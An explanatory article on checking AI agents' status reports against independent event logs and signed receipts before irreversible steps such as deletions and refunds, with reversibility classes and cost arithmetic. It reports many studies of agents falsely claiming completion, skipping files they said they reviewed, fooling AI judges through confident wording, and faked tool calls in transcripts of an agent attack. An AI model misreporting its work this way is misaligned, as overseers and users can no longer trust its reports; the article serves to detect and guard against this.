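# Checking an agent's status reports against event logs before an irreversible action

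## What is being checked, and why before an irreversible action?

Checking a status report against an event log means comparing an agent's statement about its own work with a separate record of what happened. Banks, hospitals and industrial plants do this in some form before irreversible steps such as paying out money, giving a drug or opening a valve. AI agents are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software. Their status reports need the same check because people or other programs act on them when an agent reports that a step is done.

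A browser agent running on the language model Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website. It entered a user name and password and clicked the login button, and a "Logout" link appeared. The agent correctly noted that this link meant success, but then clicked it and was logged out. In its final report, it claimed a successful login and cited as evidence the "Login" link, which had reappeared after the logout. The software raised no error. A separate check of the page detected the failure, using a success condition that the experimenter had set before the run and never shown to the agent. Another model, Mistral Small, stopped when it reached the same page with the "Logout" link.

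A failed login on a practice site does no harm, but deleting records that have no copy loses them permanently. Suppose an agent reports that it copied 1,000 customer records to an archive, and the next step deletes the originals. The log, a running record of what the copying software did, contains 997 copy events. Three records may not have been copied, or the log may be missing three entries, so it is unclear whether the deletion should go ahead.

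### Reports, events and state

An agent is an AI system, person or device that carries out a step and reports on it. Its status report describes the state of a task, such as "done", "failed" or "not started". An event is a recorded fact that something happened at a given time, with an identifier, for example "record 412 copied at 14:03". An event log is an ordered record of events. The system adds new entries to it but never changes old ones. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), an early paper on database theory, traces the rule against changing old entries to bookkeepers. If they find an error, they annotate it and add a compensating entry, so that the books stay a complete history of the business.

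A system's state is the set of values its records and devices have at one moment. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005), which describes software built around event logs, illustrates the difference between state and log with a program that tracks ships. After the ship King Roy leaves San Francisco and arrives in Hong Kong, the state holds only its current port, while the log keeps both movements. Either one was enough to refute the login agent's report, because the state at the end of the run was a page with a "Login" link, and a log of the agent's clicks would have ended with a click on "Logout".

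The log and the current state can also disagree, so it must be clear which one is authoritative. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern* defines the system of record as the authoritative source for a given piece of information. Fowler points out that designers can give that role to either the log or the current state. In the customer records example, if the archive's contents are authoritative, the 997 log entries are a reason to check the archive. If the log is authoritative, only 997 copies count as made, whatever a listing of the archive shows.

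### How far someone can undo an action

An irreversible action is one whose effect nobody can undo, or can undo only with far more trouble than waiting would cause, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. Gray sorted a computer system's actions by what must happen to them if the work they belong to fails. The system can ignore "unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It must be able to undo or redo "protected" ones, such as ordinary database operations. "Real" actions, such as those of cash dispensers and airplane wings, cannot be undone once they have happened. Gray also counted committing a transaction as a real action. A transaction is a group of actions that take effect all together or not at all, and once it commits, only a further transaction can alter its effects. For example, if an employer has underpaid someone, the remedy is a second payment for the difference.

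Gray called this second step a compensating transaction. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, applied it to long jobs. They split a job into a sequence of short transactions, and if the sequence cannot finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part already carried out. Compensation is weaker than undoing, and *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* formalizes the difference. Other transactions may have read and acted on the faulty data, and compensation leaves those transactions' effects in place. It guarantees a consistent state, but not necessarily the state that would have existed without the mistake.

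Research on AI agents has adopted these distinctions. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to stop agents from taking risky actions, describes reversibility as a matter of degree and credits earlier work in machine learning and automated planning with moving beyond a yes-or-no criterion. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five, from R0 to R4. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

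| What remains possible afterwards | Example | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing needs undoing | reading a file | idempotent | R0, no effect |
| Exact restoration | creating a file in a private folder | reversible | R1, restorable |
| Compensation at a known cost | booking a ticket that allows cancellation for a fee | compensable | R2, compensable |
| Recovery only with outside help or open-ended effort | changing access rights | no class of its own | R3, hard to recover |
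| Neither restoration nor compensation | deleting unique data without a backup | irreversible | R4, irreversible |

The two schemes classify an email sent by mistake differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, since the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, because a correction can't undo the disclosure. They differ because the first scheme is about whether the user can still get an acceptable result, while the second is about whether a consequence remains in the world. The stricter classification is safer for deciding how much evidence to require before acting.

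Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist, the party that acted must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first requirement and still fail the other two. For the customer records, how reversible the deletion is depends on whether the agent actually copied them, because the archive is the record of the prior state. If the agent's report is true, someone with the right access can restore the originals after the deletion. If it is false for three records, the deletion destroys those three permanently unless another backup exists.

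### Reversibility runs out

The class of an action also changes with time. A card payment begins as an authorisation, a hold on the customer's money that the merchant has yet to collect. At that stage, the merchant cannot refund the payment and has to cancel it, according to Stripe's developer guide *Refund and cancel payments*. Once the merchant has collected the money, a refund becomes possible. Stripe explains that a refund made shortly after the charge may appear as a reversal, in which case the original charge drops off the customer's statement. A later refund is compensation, because it appears as a separate credit and the original charge stays on the statement. The merchant has only "a very short window" to cancel a refund, according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*.

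Other payments have an explicit time limit for cancellation. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*, which covers transfers that consumers send to recipients abroad, a provider must generally honour a cancellation that it receives within 30 minutes of the payment, as long as the recipient has not yet picked up the money or received it in an account. Zhai and colleagues and *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for supervising agents that operate screens, both classify a completed financial settlement as irreversible.

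Later work by other people has a similar effect. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a text file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved original. In all four test files, this erased the second writer's work. A merge that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but it stopped without choosing between them when both had changed the same line. The files were small and artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in real offices, but it does show that undoing an action can do damage even when there is a backup.

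A fixed list of dangerous commands is therefore a poor guide. In the same study, unsaved text in a plain form field could be recovered after closing the browser tab in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. People also disagree about the labels. One of the two authors, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 tools that agents can call. Only 75 ratings matched the project's existing draft register, and 67 were more severe. One AI-assisted reviewer cannot establish which labels are right, but a gap of that size suggests that they are far from obvious. The register classes unrecognised commands as irreversible.

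### Why the check comes first

Zhai and colleagues state as a formal proposition that once an agent has carried out an irreversible action that conflicts with the user's wishes, no later planning can satisfy those wishes in full. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the proposition is closer to a clarification than a discovery. Its practical content is their advice to redesign tools so that undoing is possible, or to rearrange the work so that irreversible steps come late. They also measure how exposed a task is:

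ρ = (tools that change nothing or allow an exact undo) / (all tools available for the task)

A low value of ρ indicates risk, but a high value is only weak evidence of safety, because the ratio counts tools without accounting for how often the agent uses each one or how much each can destroy. For example, a task with 19 harmless tools and one delete command scores 0.95, even though a single call to that command can erase the data.

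*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) draws the rule for supervision: the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it justifies before execution. Simple arithmetic supports this. Let p be the chance that the report is false, d the share of false reports that a check detects, L the loss if the action goes ahead on a false report, and c the cost of checking, including delay and false alarms. The check pays for itself when

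p × d × L > c.

Suppose that one report in 100 is false and that the check detects 90% of false reports. If a wrong deletion costs $10,000, the check saves an average of $90 each time it runs. If a backup reduces the loss to $20 of staff time, the average saving falls to 18 cents, and a check that costs a dollar is a waste. The share of false reports differs widely between agents and tasks, but the loss from a wrong irreversible action is so large that even a small share matters.

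### Two ways for a report to be false

False success is an AI agent's claim that a task is complete when the state a program can read from the environment shows that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term in this sense, which does not imply an intention to deceive. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes embodied agents, which move about and handle objects, that reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, and the test could not distinguish between the two. In both cases, relying on the report means that the next step runs too early, so originals are deleted without a copy or goods leave the warehouse before the money has arrived.

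The opposite error, false non-completion, is a report that work is not done when it is. Although nothing proceeds on the basis of such a report, it can lead someone to repeat the step, and a second payment or dose can do more harm than a delay. *Done, But Not Sure* also found agents that had reached their goal and kept moving around without ever reporting it. A supervisor who hears nothing may well start the task again. The login agent's extra click resembles this failure to stop at the goal, although its run ended in false success.

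Recovery procedures can also lead an agent to report a completed action as not done. Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's working memory, which an operator can always roll back, from the changes the agent has made in the world. After a crash, an operator may restore the agent to a point before it made a payment. The agent then has no trace of the payment, though the payee still has the money. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what a restored agent may retry.

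No single rule for doubtful cases prevents both repeating a step that was done and skipping one that wasn't. Repeating the step when unsure works for copying a record, if the second copy overwrites the first, but is dangerous for giving a drug. Assuming the step was done prevents a double dose, but it also allows the original record to be deleted when a copy may not exist. The right rule depends on the step and on the one that follows it.

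### Three verdicts

A check has three possible verdicts. The report is confirmed if the recorded events support it, and the next step may go ahead. It is contradicted if the events are incompatible with it, in which case the next step stops and someone has to repair a fault. It is undetermined if the events available at that moment are not enough to confirm or contradict it.

Undetermined cases are the hardest to handle. In the archive case, a count of 997 contradicts the report only if the log captures every copy and has already received every entry. If that isn't known, the report could be true or false. A system that allows only "yes" and "no" must either answer "yes" and risk accepting a false success just before the deletion, or answer "no" and send the agent back to repeat the work, which is harmless for most copying jobs but could be fatal for an infusion. Waiting for more evidence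 avoids both mistakes for a while, but a patient may need the drug now, or a cancellation window may close. The check's designers therefore have to settle in advance how long an undetermined case may wait and who decides what to do when that time runs out.

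## How often are agents' reports about their own work false?

In tests of AI agents published in 2026, the share of runs that ended in a false claim of completion ranged from about one in sixteen to more than one in three. The figures differ partly because some tasks are harder, and partly because some researchers divide by all runs, others by only the failed runs, and others by only the runs in which the agent claimed success. The last measure matters most before an irreversible action, such as deleting the original records, because the person deciding has a report of "done" and needs to know how likely it is to be false.

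### File reviews with unread files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents folders of files and asked them to review every file. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios, including a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. They ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. The work was feasible because the tools worked and the files fitted into every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

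The benchmark compares the agent's final report with the transcript, a record of every tool call and its output. A program counts a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the output. This is a generous standard, since one line of a long file is enough. Even so, agents touched every file in only 366 runs. In the other 774, or 67.9% of all runs, at least one file stayed unread. An AI judge, which received the list of untouched files, then sorted those 774 runs by what the agent had reported:

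- In 409 runs (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- In 213 runs (27.5%), it did not mention the gap.
- In 152 runs (19.6%), it disclosed the gap.

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and these make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Only the 409 explicit claims are false statements that a log of file reads could contradict. A report that omits the gap may contain no false sentence, so a check has to compare the log with the instruction as well as with the report. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs, but it never just omitted the gap. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs and just omitted the gap in 65.9%.

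Each folder also held one to four planted defects. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that had touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, compared with 58.2% for those that falsely claimed a complete review and 76.8% for those that admitted a gap. Admitting a gap warns the reader that someone needs to look again, even though it doesn't indicate a better review.

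Some agents hand parts of a job to subagents, which are other instances of a model that report back to them. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the share of runs that touched every file, but 83 to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. This share was higher with subagents than without for the Claude models, and at or near 100% either way for the GPT models.

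These rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they used large folders because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar anecdote from ordinary use. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through 80 files. The agent reported all 80 as done but had opened only 11.

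### Customer service, with and without a second party

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measures how often agents falsely claim success in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a simulation in which AI agents handle customer requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program checks whether each run's final state matches the state that the task required. Agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730. In 616 of the failures (35.6%), the agent claimed success in its closing message. In 753, the agent admitted the failure, asked a question or handed the customer over to a person. The closing messages in the remaining 361 were ambiguous. A search for typical phrases classified the messages, and it agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 cases.

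The share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in its false successes this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

False success made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether it works. Having a second party who can check the work may keep reports accurate, but only telecom had such a party, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways.

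The same paper also has older data, mainly of historical interest, on coding agents built on GPT-4o-era models. These agents worked in simulated personal apps, such as email and payments, and wrote "success" or "fail" to a database field when they finished. They wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had an entry (75.8%). This count excludes two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome.

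### From failed runs to false reports

A share of failed runs cannot serve directly as p, the chance that a report is false, when weighing the cost of a check. For reports of "done", p also depends on how often the agent fails. Let f be the share of runs that fail, q the share of failed runs in which the agent claims success, and s the share of successful runs in which it does so. Then

p = (f × q) / (f × q + (1 − f) × s).

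Suppose an agent reports "done" after 80% of its failed runs (q) and all of its successful ones (s). If it fails in 2% of runs, about 1.6% of its "done" reports are false. If it fails in 30% of runs, about 26% of its "done" reports are false. A "done" report is about sixteen times as likely to be false on the harder work, even though the agent's reporting habits are the same.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks in which they controlled simulated robot arms. The tasks included solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and inserting a graphics card. A scoring program judged the outcomes, and the agents never saw its verdicts. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. Both succeeded often enough that only 26.0% of Claude Code's completion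 claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false.

| Test | Failed runs in which the agent claimed success | All runs with a false claim | Completion claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues, file reviews | 52.8% | 35.9% | at least 53% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, customer service | 35.6% | 6.2% | at least 7% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | 82.1% | about 25% | 26.0% |
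| Bai and colleagues, Codex | 70.9% | about 20% | 21.8% |

In the first row, an incomplete review counts as a failed run. The two minimum values are based on the assumption that every successful run ended in a claim of success. If some did not, the true share is higher.

The robot agents often had evidence that their claims were false. In an analysis of 23 tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh AI judge only the last camera images the agent had received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again. The researchers also tested automatic checks on single grasps and placements. When the software told the agent about a failed step, the share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. When it also retried the step, the share fell to 75.0%, but no more tasks succeeded.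 A task can therefore fail even when the log confirms every step.

### Why AI judges miss false success

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tests this with five judge models and five ways of asking. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the transcript without the closing message. Giving it the full task specification did not help.

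The judges seem to rely on tone. Each received failed runs, some in which the agent admitted the failure and some in which it claimed success. In 70 to 82% of pairs with one run of each kind, the judge rated the honest run as more likely to have failed. When an agent writes "your refund has been processed", a judge takes that kind of sentence as evidence of a refund.

Much simpler programs did better. One that counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on tasks it had not seen. A close variant, which flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, caught 72% of false successes, against 13% for the best judge, and half of its flags were false alarms. But these programs learn the vocabulary of one domain, and their AUROC dropped to 0.70 or less when they were moved between airline and retail tasks. They also depend on wording. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest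 failure messages in a confident style changed the result in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. People can use a program like this to choose which reports to read first, but its output is not strong enough evidence to justify deleting the only copy of something.

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it works, from three small open models. Its AUROC was on average 0.086 higher than that of the best AI judge. When the classifier signalled a high risk, the software prompted the agent to review its own history, which reduced unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average. The method needs access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a proprietary model normally don't have.

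AI judges are more useful when they have better evidence than the agent's own account. The judge in OverclaimBench used a list of untouched files compiled by a program, and the judge in the robot study used pictures of the result. Transcripts can also be unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. This is one reason to prefer receipts, which the executing system signs.

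### Reports that lag behind the work

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked agents to report throughout a task, not only at the end. On tau2-bench's telecom tasks, every message to the customer had to finish with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but work remains, or completed. A program determined the correct label by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state.

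Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks usually omitted the stage label. Among those that did report it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at 91 to 99% of checkpoints before acting and at 87 to 89% after finishing, but at only 6 to 12% during the work. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage before the first change. A supervisor who relies on such a label may order the same change twice.

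The newest models make their mistakes at a different point. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right at 74 to 100% of checkpoints during a task, but at only 48 to 64% once the task was complete. Every wrong label on a completed task named an earlier stage, so the models were reporting finished work as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra also added extra formatting to its labels, so a program that checked the format strictly rejected all of them, even though its mid-task labels were all correct once the formatting was removed.

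Some of these errors may occur because "completed" is ambiguous. The errors were related to whether the agent had passed the case to a human and whether the customer had confirmed that the problem was gone. An agent could reasonably wait for the customer's confirmation before reporting completion, even if the database already has the right values. The data cannot show how many of the errors this explains, but defining "completed" as a particular state of the records would remove the ambiguity.

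Wang and colleagues also built a test from 12 scripted scenarios in which they could demand a report at any point. The main problem was missing reports. Agents replied without the label or made the next tool call instead, especially when an action was available or pending. Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported significantly better after completion than before, by 29 to 89 percentage points. A system that relies on reports therefore needs a rule for missing ones, and the only safe rule is to treat the status as "undetermined".

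### Who decides when to stop

Many agent frameworks, the programs that run a model in a loop, end a task when the model signals that it is finished. In one telecom run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent called the "done" command although the connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200. The framework then stopped the run.

Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of ending a run, using eight models, 12 scenarios and six repetitions. In one setup, the framework looked for a status marker in the agent's messages, and in the other it stopped when the agent made no further tool call. Agents completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks in the marker setup (confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4). Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of runs in that setup, while missing markers ended 22.7%. Only the marker setup included instructions about reporting,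 so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference. The researchers recommend checking progress reports against independent task state wherever it exists.

### Fix announcements and inherited summaries

Two smaller studies show how, outside a benchmark, a false report can arise and a check can go wrong. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) re-checked ten announcements on a platform for AI agents, each saying that a fault in a named program file had been fixed. They could not confirm four of the ten at the named place. In two of the four, the protective code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a file with the right name but in another directory. In the fourth, the code was in the named file after all, and they could not reproduce their own negative result.

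The four cases therefore include no clear example of a fix that didn't exist. Three of the ten claims also failed a timestamp test because nobody had modified the file after the announcement, which is what one would expect if someone fixed the fault before announcing the fix. Lei and Lei operate the account that made the announcements, so this is weak evidence about how often such claims are false. The cases do show that a checker has to record exactly where it looked and what it looked for.

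*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a false report that passed from one agent session to the next. When a session in Claude Code grows too long, the program replaces the earlier text with a summary. A script querying an outside service had displayed two results but not yet saved them when a time limit stopped it. The summary listed both queries as completed, and a new session running on a different model treated this as fact, although the output file contained no successful result. The paper is based on one user's experience and adds three similar cases. In one, a database synchronisation had failed for twenty days while the agent reported the system as operational because no error message had appeared.

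### What developers disclose

Developers now track this behaviour. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which accompany new models and describe their testing, include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. According to Nolan, OpenAI had acknowledged a year earlier that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have completed very difficult or impossible programming tasks.

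According to a second-hand account of Anthropic's system card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures can be right because the tests measure different things, so a low score on one kind of report doesn't guarantee a low score on another.

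### Proposed causes

The most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. If the people or programs that grade a model's work have mainly its final report to go on, a confident claim can earn as much reward as finished work, with less effort. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure, but 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues favour the training explanation but did not test it. They also describe a variant in which training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, and so never learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it.

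The experts Nolan interviewed also cite pressure to save computing costs as a cause, since it may teach models to do less than users ask. None of these causes easily explains why the newest models in the progress study finished their tasks but reported being at an earlier stage. A model that had simply learned to claim success would have reported that it was finished.

Lost context is a second possible cause, and the killed script is a clear example. It doesn't explain every false report, because the OverclaimBench files fitted into the context window and agents still misreported what they had read. Wang and colleagues also told agents which stage the task had reached, but this did not generally make their reports accurate. What the agent expects to happen next seems to matter too. When the researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system,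 false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one caused the increase.

Agents may also make false reports because they ignore errors or never look at the result. The robot study supports this most directly, since the agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again. But telling the agents about failed steps reduced their false claims only slightly. No experiment has yet varied training, context and feedback separately in the same agents, so we don't know how much each contributes.

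### Benchmark rates and deployment rates

None of these percentages measures how often agents make false reports in everyday use. The everyday rate may be lower, because researchers choose tasks that are hard enough to produce failures, while a company may give its agents mostly routine work. It may also be higher, for example if sessions last for days or nobody has defined what counts as done. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions from actual use, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That figure doesn't show what share of sessions contained a false report, or what share of reports were false.

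To measure p for a particular agent and task, an operator has to compare a random sample of "done" reports with the actual state. A small sample can miss a low rate of false reports. If none of 300 checked reports is false, p could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that triggers 10,000 deletions a year would trigger about 100 of them on a false report.

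## When does a log entry prove that something happened?

Checking a report of "done" against a log only works if the logged events are evidence for that claim. For example, an entry showing that an agent requested a refund doesn't show that the customer received the money. Whether an entry proves a claim depends on which stage of the action it records, who wrote it and what kind of claim it is.

### One refund, six stages

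Suppose a customer closes an account with an online shop and wants $80 back. The shop's AI agent reports, "I have refunded the $80." The next step deletes the account and its payment details, so a failed refund would be hard to resend. Records of this refund can exist at six successive stages.

| Stage | Example of an entry | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The agent's notes contain a plan to refund $80 | The agent planned a refund |
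| Requested | The shop's software logs a refund request to the payment provider | The agent asked for a refund |
| Accepted | The provider replies with a refund number and the status "pending" | The provider took on the request |
| Executed | The provider's ledger shows $80 leaving the shop's balance | The provider carried out the refund |
| Effect observed | The customer's bank shows a credit of $80 | The money arrived |
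| Final | The time for reversals has passed and no earlier request is still open | The refund will stand, and no second one will follow |

The agent's report is about the fourth stage, but the customer will read it as being about the fifth. The log can contain entries from the first three stages even if the refund never happened. In a test described in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent tried to close a support ticket under the wrong name. The system refused, and the ticket data did not change. A second request with the right name succeeded, so a log of requests would have listed two actions even though only one took effect.

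An "accepted" entry doesn't prove that the requested action happened, though it is easy to mistake for proof because it comes from the other party. *TraceGrant* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do over a network, does not count sending a call, the reply to it, or the model's statement of success as proof that the effect occurred. Engineers in industrial plants make a similar distinction between a valve's commanded position and its measured position.

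The last stage matters when a request has timed out and the agent has sent another. The provider's records may correctly show one refund while the first request is still on its way, and that request may then produce a second refund. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore distinguishes an accurate count from a final one. To get a final count, the shop needs a limit from the provider on how long an accepted request can take to have its effect. If that limit is ten minutes, the shop can stop sending requests, wait ten minutes and then count.

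### Why early entries cannot settle later claims

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a different process, withdrawing an agent's permissions, into six similar stages. The test system had eight gateways, which are programs that allow or block an agent's tool calls. Two receivers each passed the withdrawal on to four gateways. When the researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the withdrawal, but the withdrawal never reached its gateways. Of 225 calls that the gateways should have blocked, 112 took effect, and the result was the same in all 30 repetitions. No such calls took effect when the connection worked.

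The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four isolated gateways, so the figure shows that the gap can occur, not how often it does. Their more general argument is a short proof that compares two runs with identical records up to the point where both receivers have stored the withdrawal. In the first run, every gateway then blocks the calls, and in the second, one gateway lets a call through. A checker that sees only the shared records has to give both runs the same verdict. If it answers "complete", it is wrong about the second run, and if it answers "not complete", it can never confirm the first.

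Likewise, the provider replies "pending" to the refund request whether the bank later credits the money or rejects it because the customer has closed the bank account. Only a later entry or a further assumption, such as a contract under which the provider guarantees every accepted refund, can distinguish the two cases. A shop that relies on such a contract should know that it is making this assumption. In eight test cases, Liu and colleagues got seven false completions when they treated storage by the receivers as completion, five when they treated confirmation by the gateways as completion, and none when they also required a separate observation of the effects.

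### What makes an entry count as evidence

An entry from the right stage must still meet four conditions before it can settle a claim.

A log entry proves that an action happened only if the system that executed the action wrote the entry. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) reports that most commercial monitoring tools for agents collect their records from inside the agent's own software. A faulty or hijacked agent can then omit, change or invent entries. METR found faked tool calls in transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, which shows that this is a practical problem. Figuera compares the remedy to the old commercial practice of witnesses putting their own seals on a contract. For the refund, the executing system wrote the provider's ledger but not the agent's activity log.

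The log entry and the agent's claim must share an identifier, such as a refund number or an idempotency key (an identifier sent with the request). Otherwise, if the agent reports an $80 refund, an entry for another $80 refund to the same customer last month could be mistaken for evidence of the new one.

The object, amount and time must also match the agent's report. A refund of $8.00, or one to the wrong customer, is a real event that doesn't support the report. *Verify by Doing* (2026), which gives AI evaluators written rules for judging agents' work, lists similar errors, including an operation that succeeded on the wrong subject and a message that the agent drafted but never sent. It also requires evaluators to repeat old observations for each new run, since the facts may have changed.

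Finally, someone must be able to check the order of the entries. The log can number them or link them in a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. A service can write a false time into its own record, so Figuera relies on the time at which a separate public log accepted the entry.

### Five kinds of claim

Even a good entry supports some claims better than others.

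| Claim | What confirms it | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| It happened | one matching entry | no matching entry in a complete log |
| It happened exactly once | one matching entry in a complete log | two matching entries, or none in a complete log |
| A happened before B | both entries, in an order that can be trusted | both entries in the opposite order |
| It did not happen | no matching entry in a complete log | one matching entry |
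| It was done well | nothing in a log of actions | a missing step that good work requires |

An order marked "refunded" looks the same after one refund as after two, so the final state doesn't show how many refunds took place. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), a framework for testing agents in business software, therefore checks the final state and also counts the ledger entries for each operation's identifier. It distinguishes requests from effects, because a provider that recognises a repeated request may carry it out only once. The ledger entries prove only a minimum number of refunds, so one entry doesn't prove that there was exactly one refund.

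A single numbered log that contains both events is better evidence of their order than two separate logs. With separate logs, the order depends on how closely the clocks agree. Liu and colleagues kept the clocks of their 16 machines within 10 milliseconds of each other, so events logged 5 milliseconds apart on two of those machines could have happened in either order.

Absence is harder to prove because, as with the three missing copy events, the log may have failed to record what happened. Let h be the chance that the refund happened, as judged before anyone looks at the log, and k the log completeness, the share of real refunds that the log ever records. If the search finds no entry, the chance that the refund happened anyway is

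h × (1 − k) / (h × (1 − k) + 1 − h).

With h at 50%, if the log shows no refund, the chance that one was made anyway is about 1% for a log that records 99% of refunds and about 9% for one that records 90%. If there was already good reason to expect a refund, so that h is 90%, the chance with the 90% log rises to 47%, and sending the money again would be almost as likely as not to duplicate a refund. The formula also assumes that refunds go missing from the log at random. If the log never includes refunds that staff make by hand, its average completeness is a poor guide to a case that staff handled.

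A search can also miss an entry that exists. Figuera points out that if a log operator returns only ten of twenty records, those ten still pass every check. The index may also be incomplete, or the searcher may have searched the wrong log. Possible remedies are a signed statement from the log operator that the results are complete, a download of the whole log, or copies in several independent logs. None of these helps if the agent acted through a channel that no log covers, because the resulting empty log looks the same as one from an agent that did nothing.

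A log of actions can't confirm the claim "reviewed carefully", because no event corresponds to care. It can only disprove the claim, for example by showing that the agent never opened half the files. Opening a file doesn't mean understanding it, as the defects that agents missed in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues show. A supervisor can ask for claims that can be checked against the log, such as "opened all 80 files" or "ran the 40 required tests", and judge the quality of the work by inspecting a sample.

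Incomplete evidence can still disprove a claim. If the log shows two refunds, the claim that exactly one was issued is false, whatever else is missing. *AZOWL AgentOps* marks an outcome as unknown when the evidence for it is missing, but still reports any violation that the available evidence establishes.

### How a signed receipt works

A receipt is a record of an action signed by the system that executed it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a simple version called NabaOS, published in March 2026. It checks an agent's answers against the tool calls behind them:

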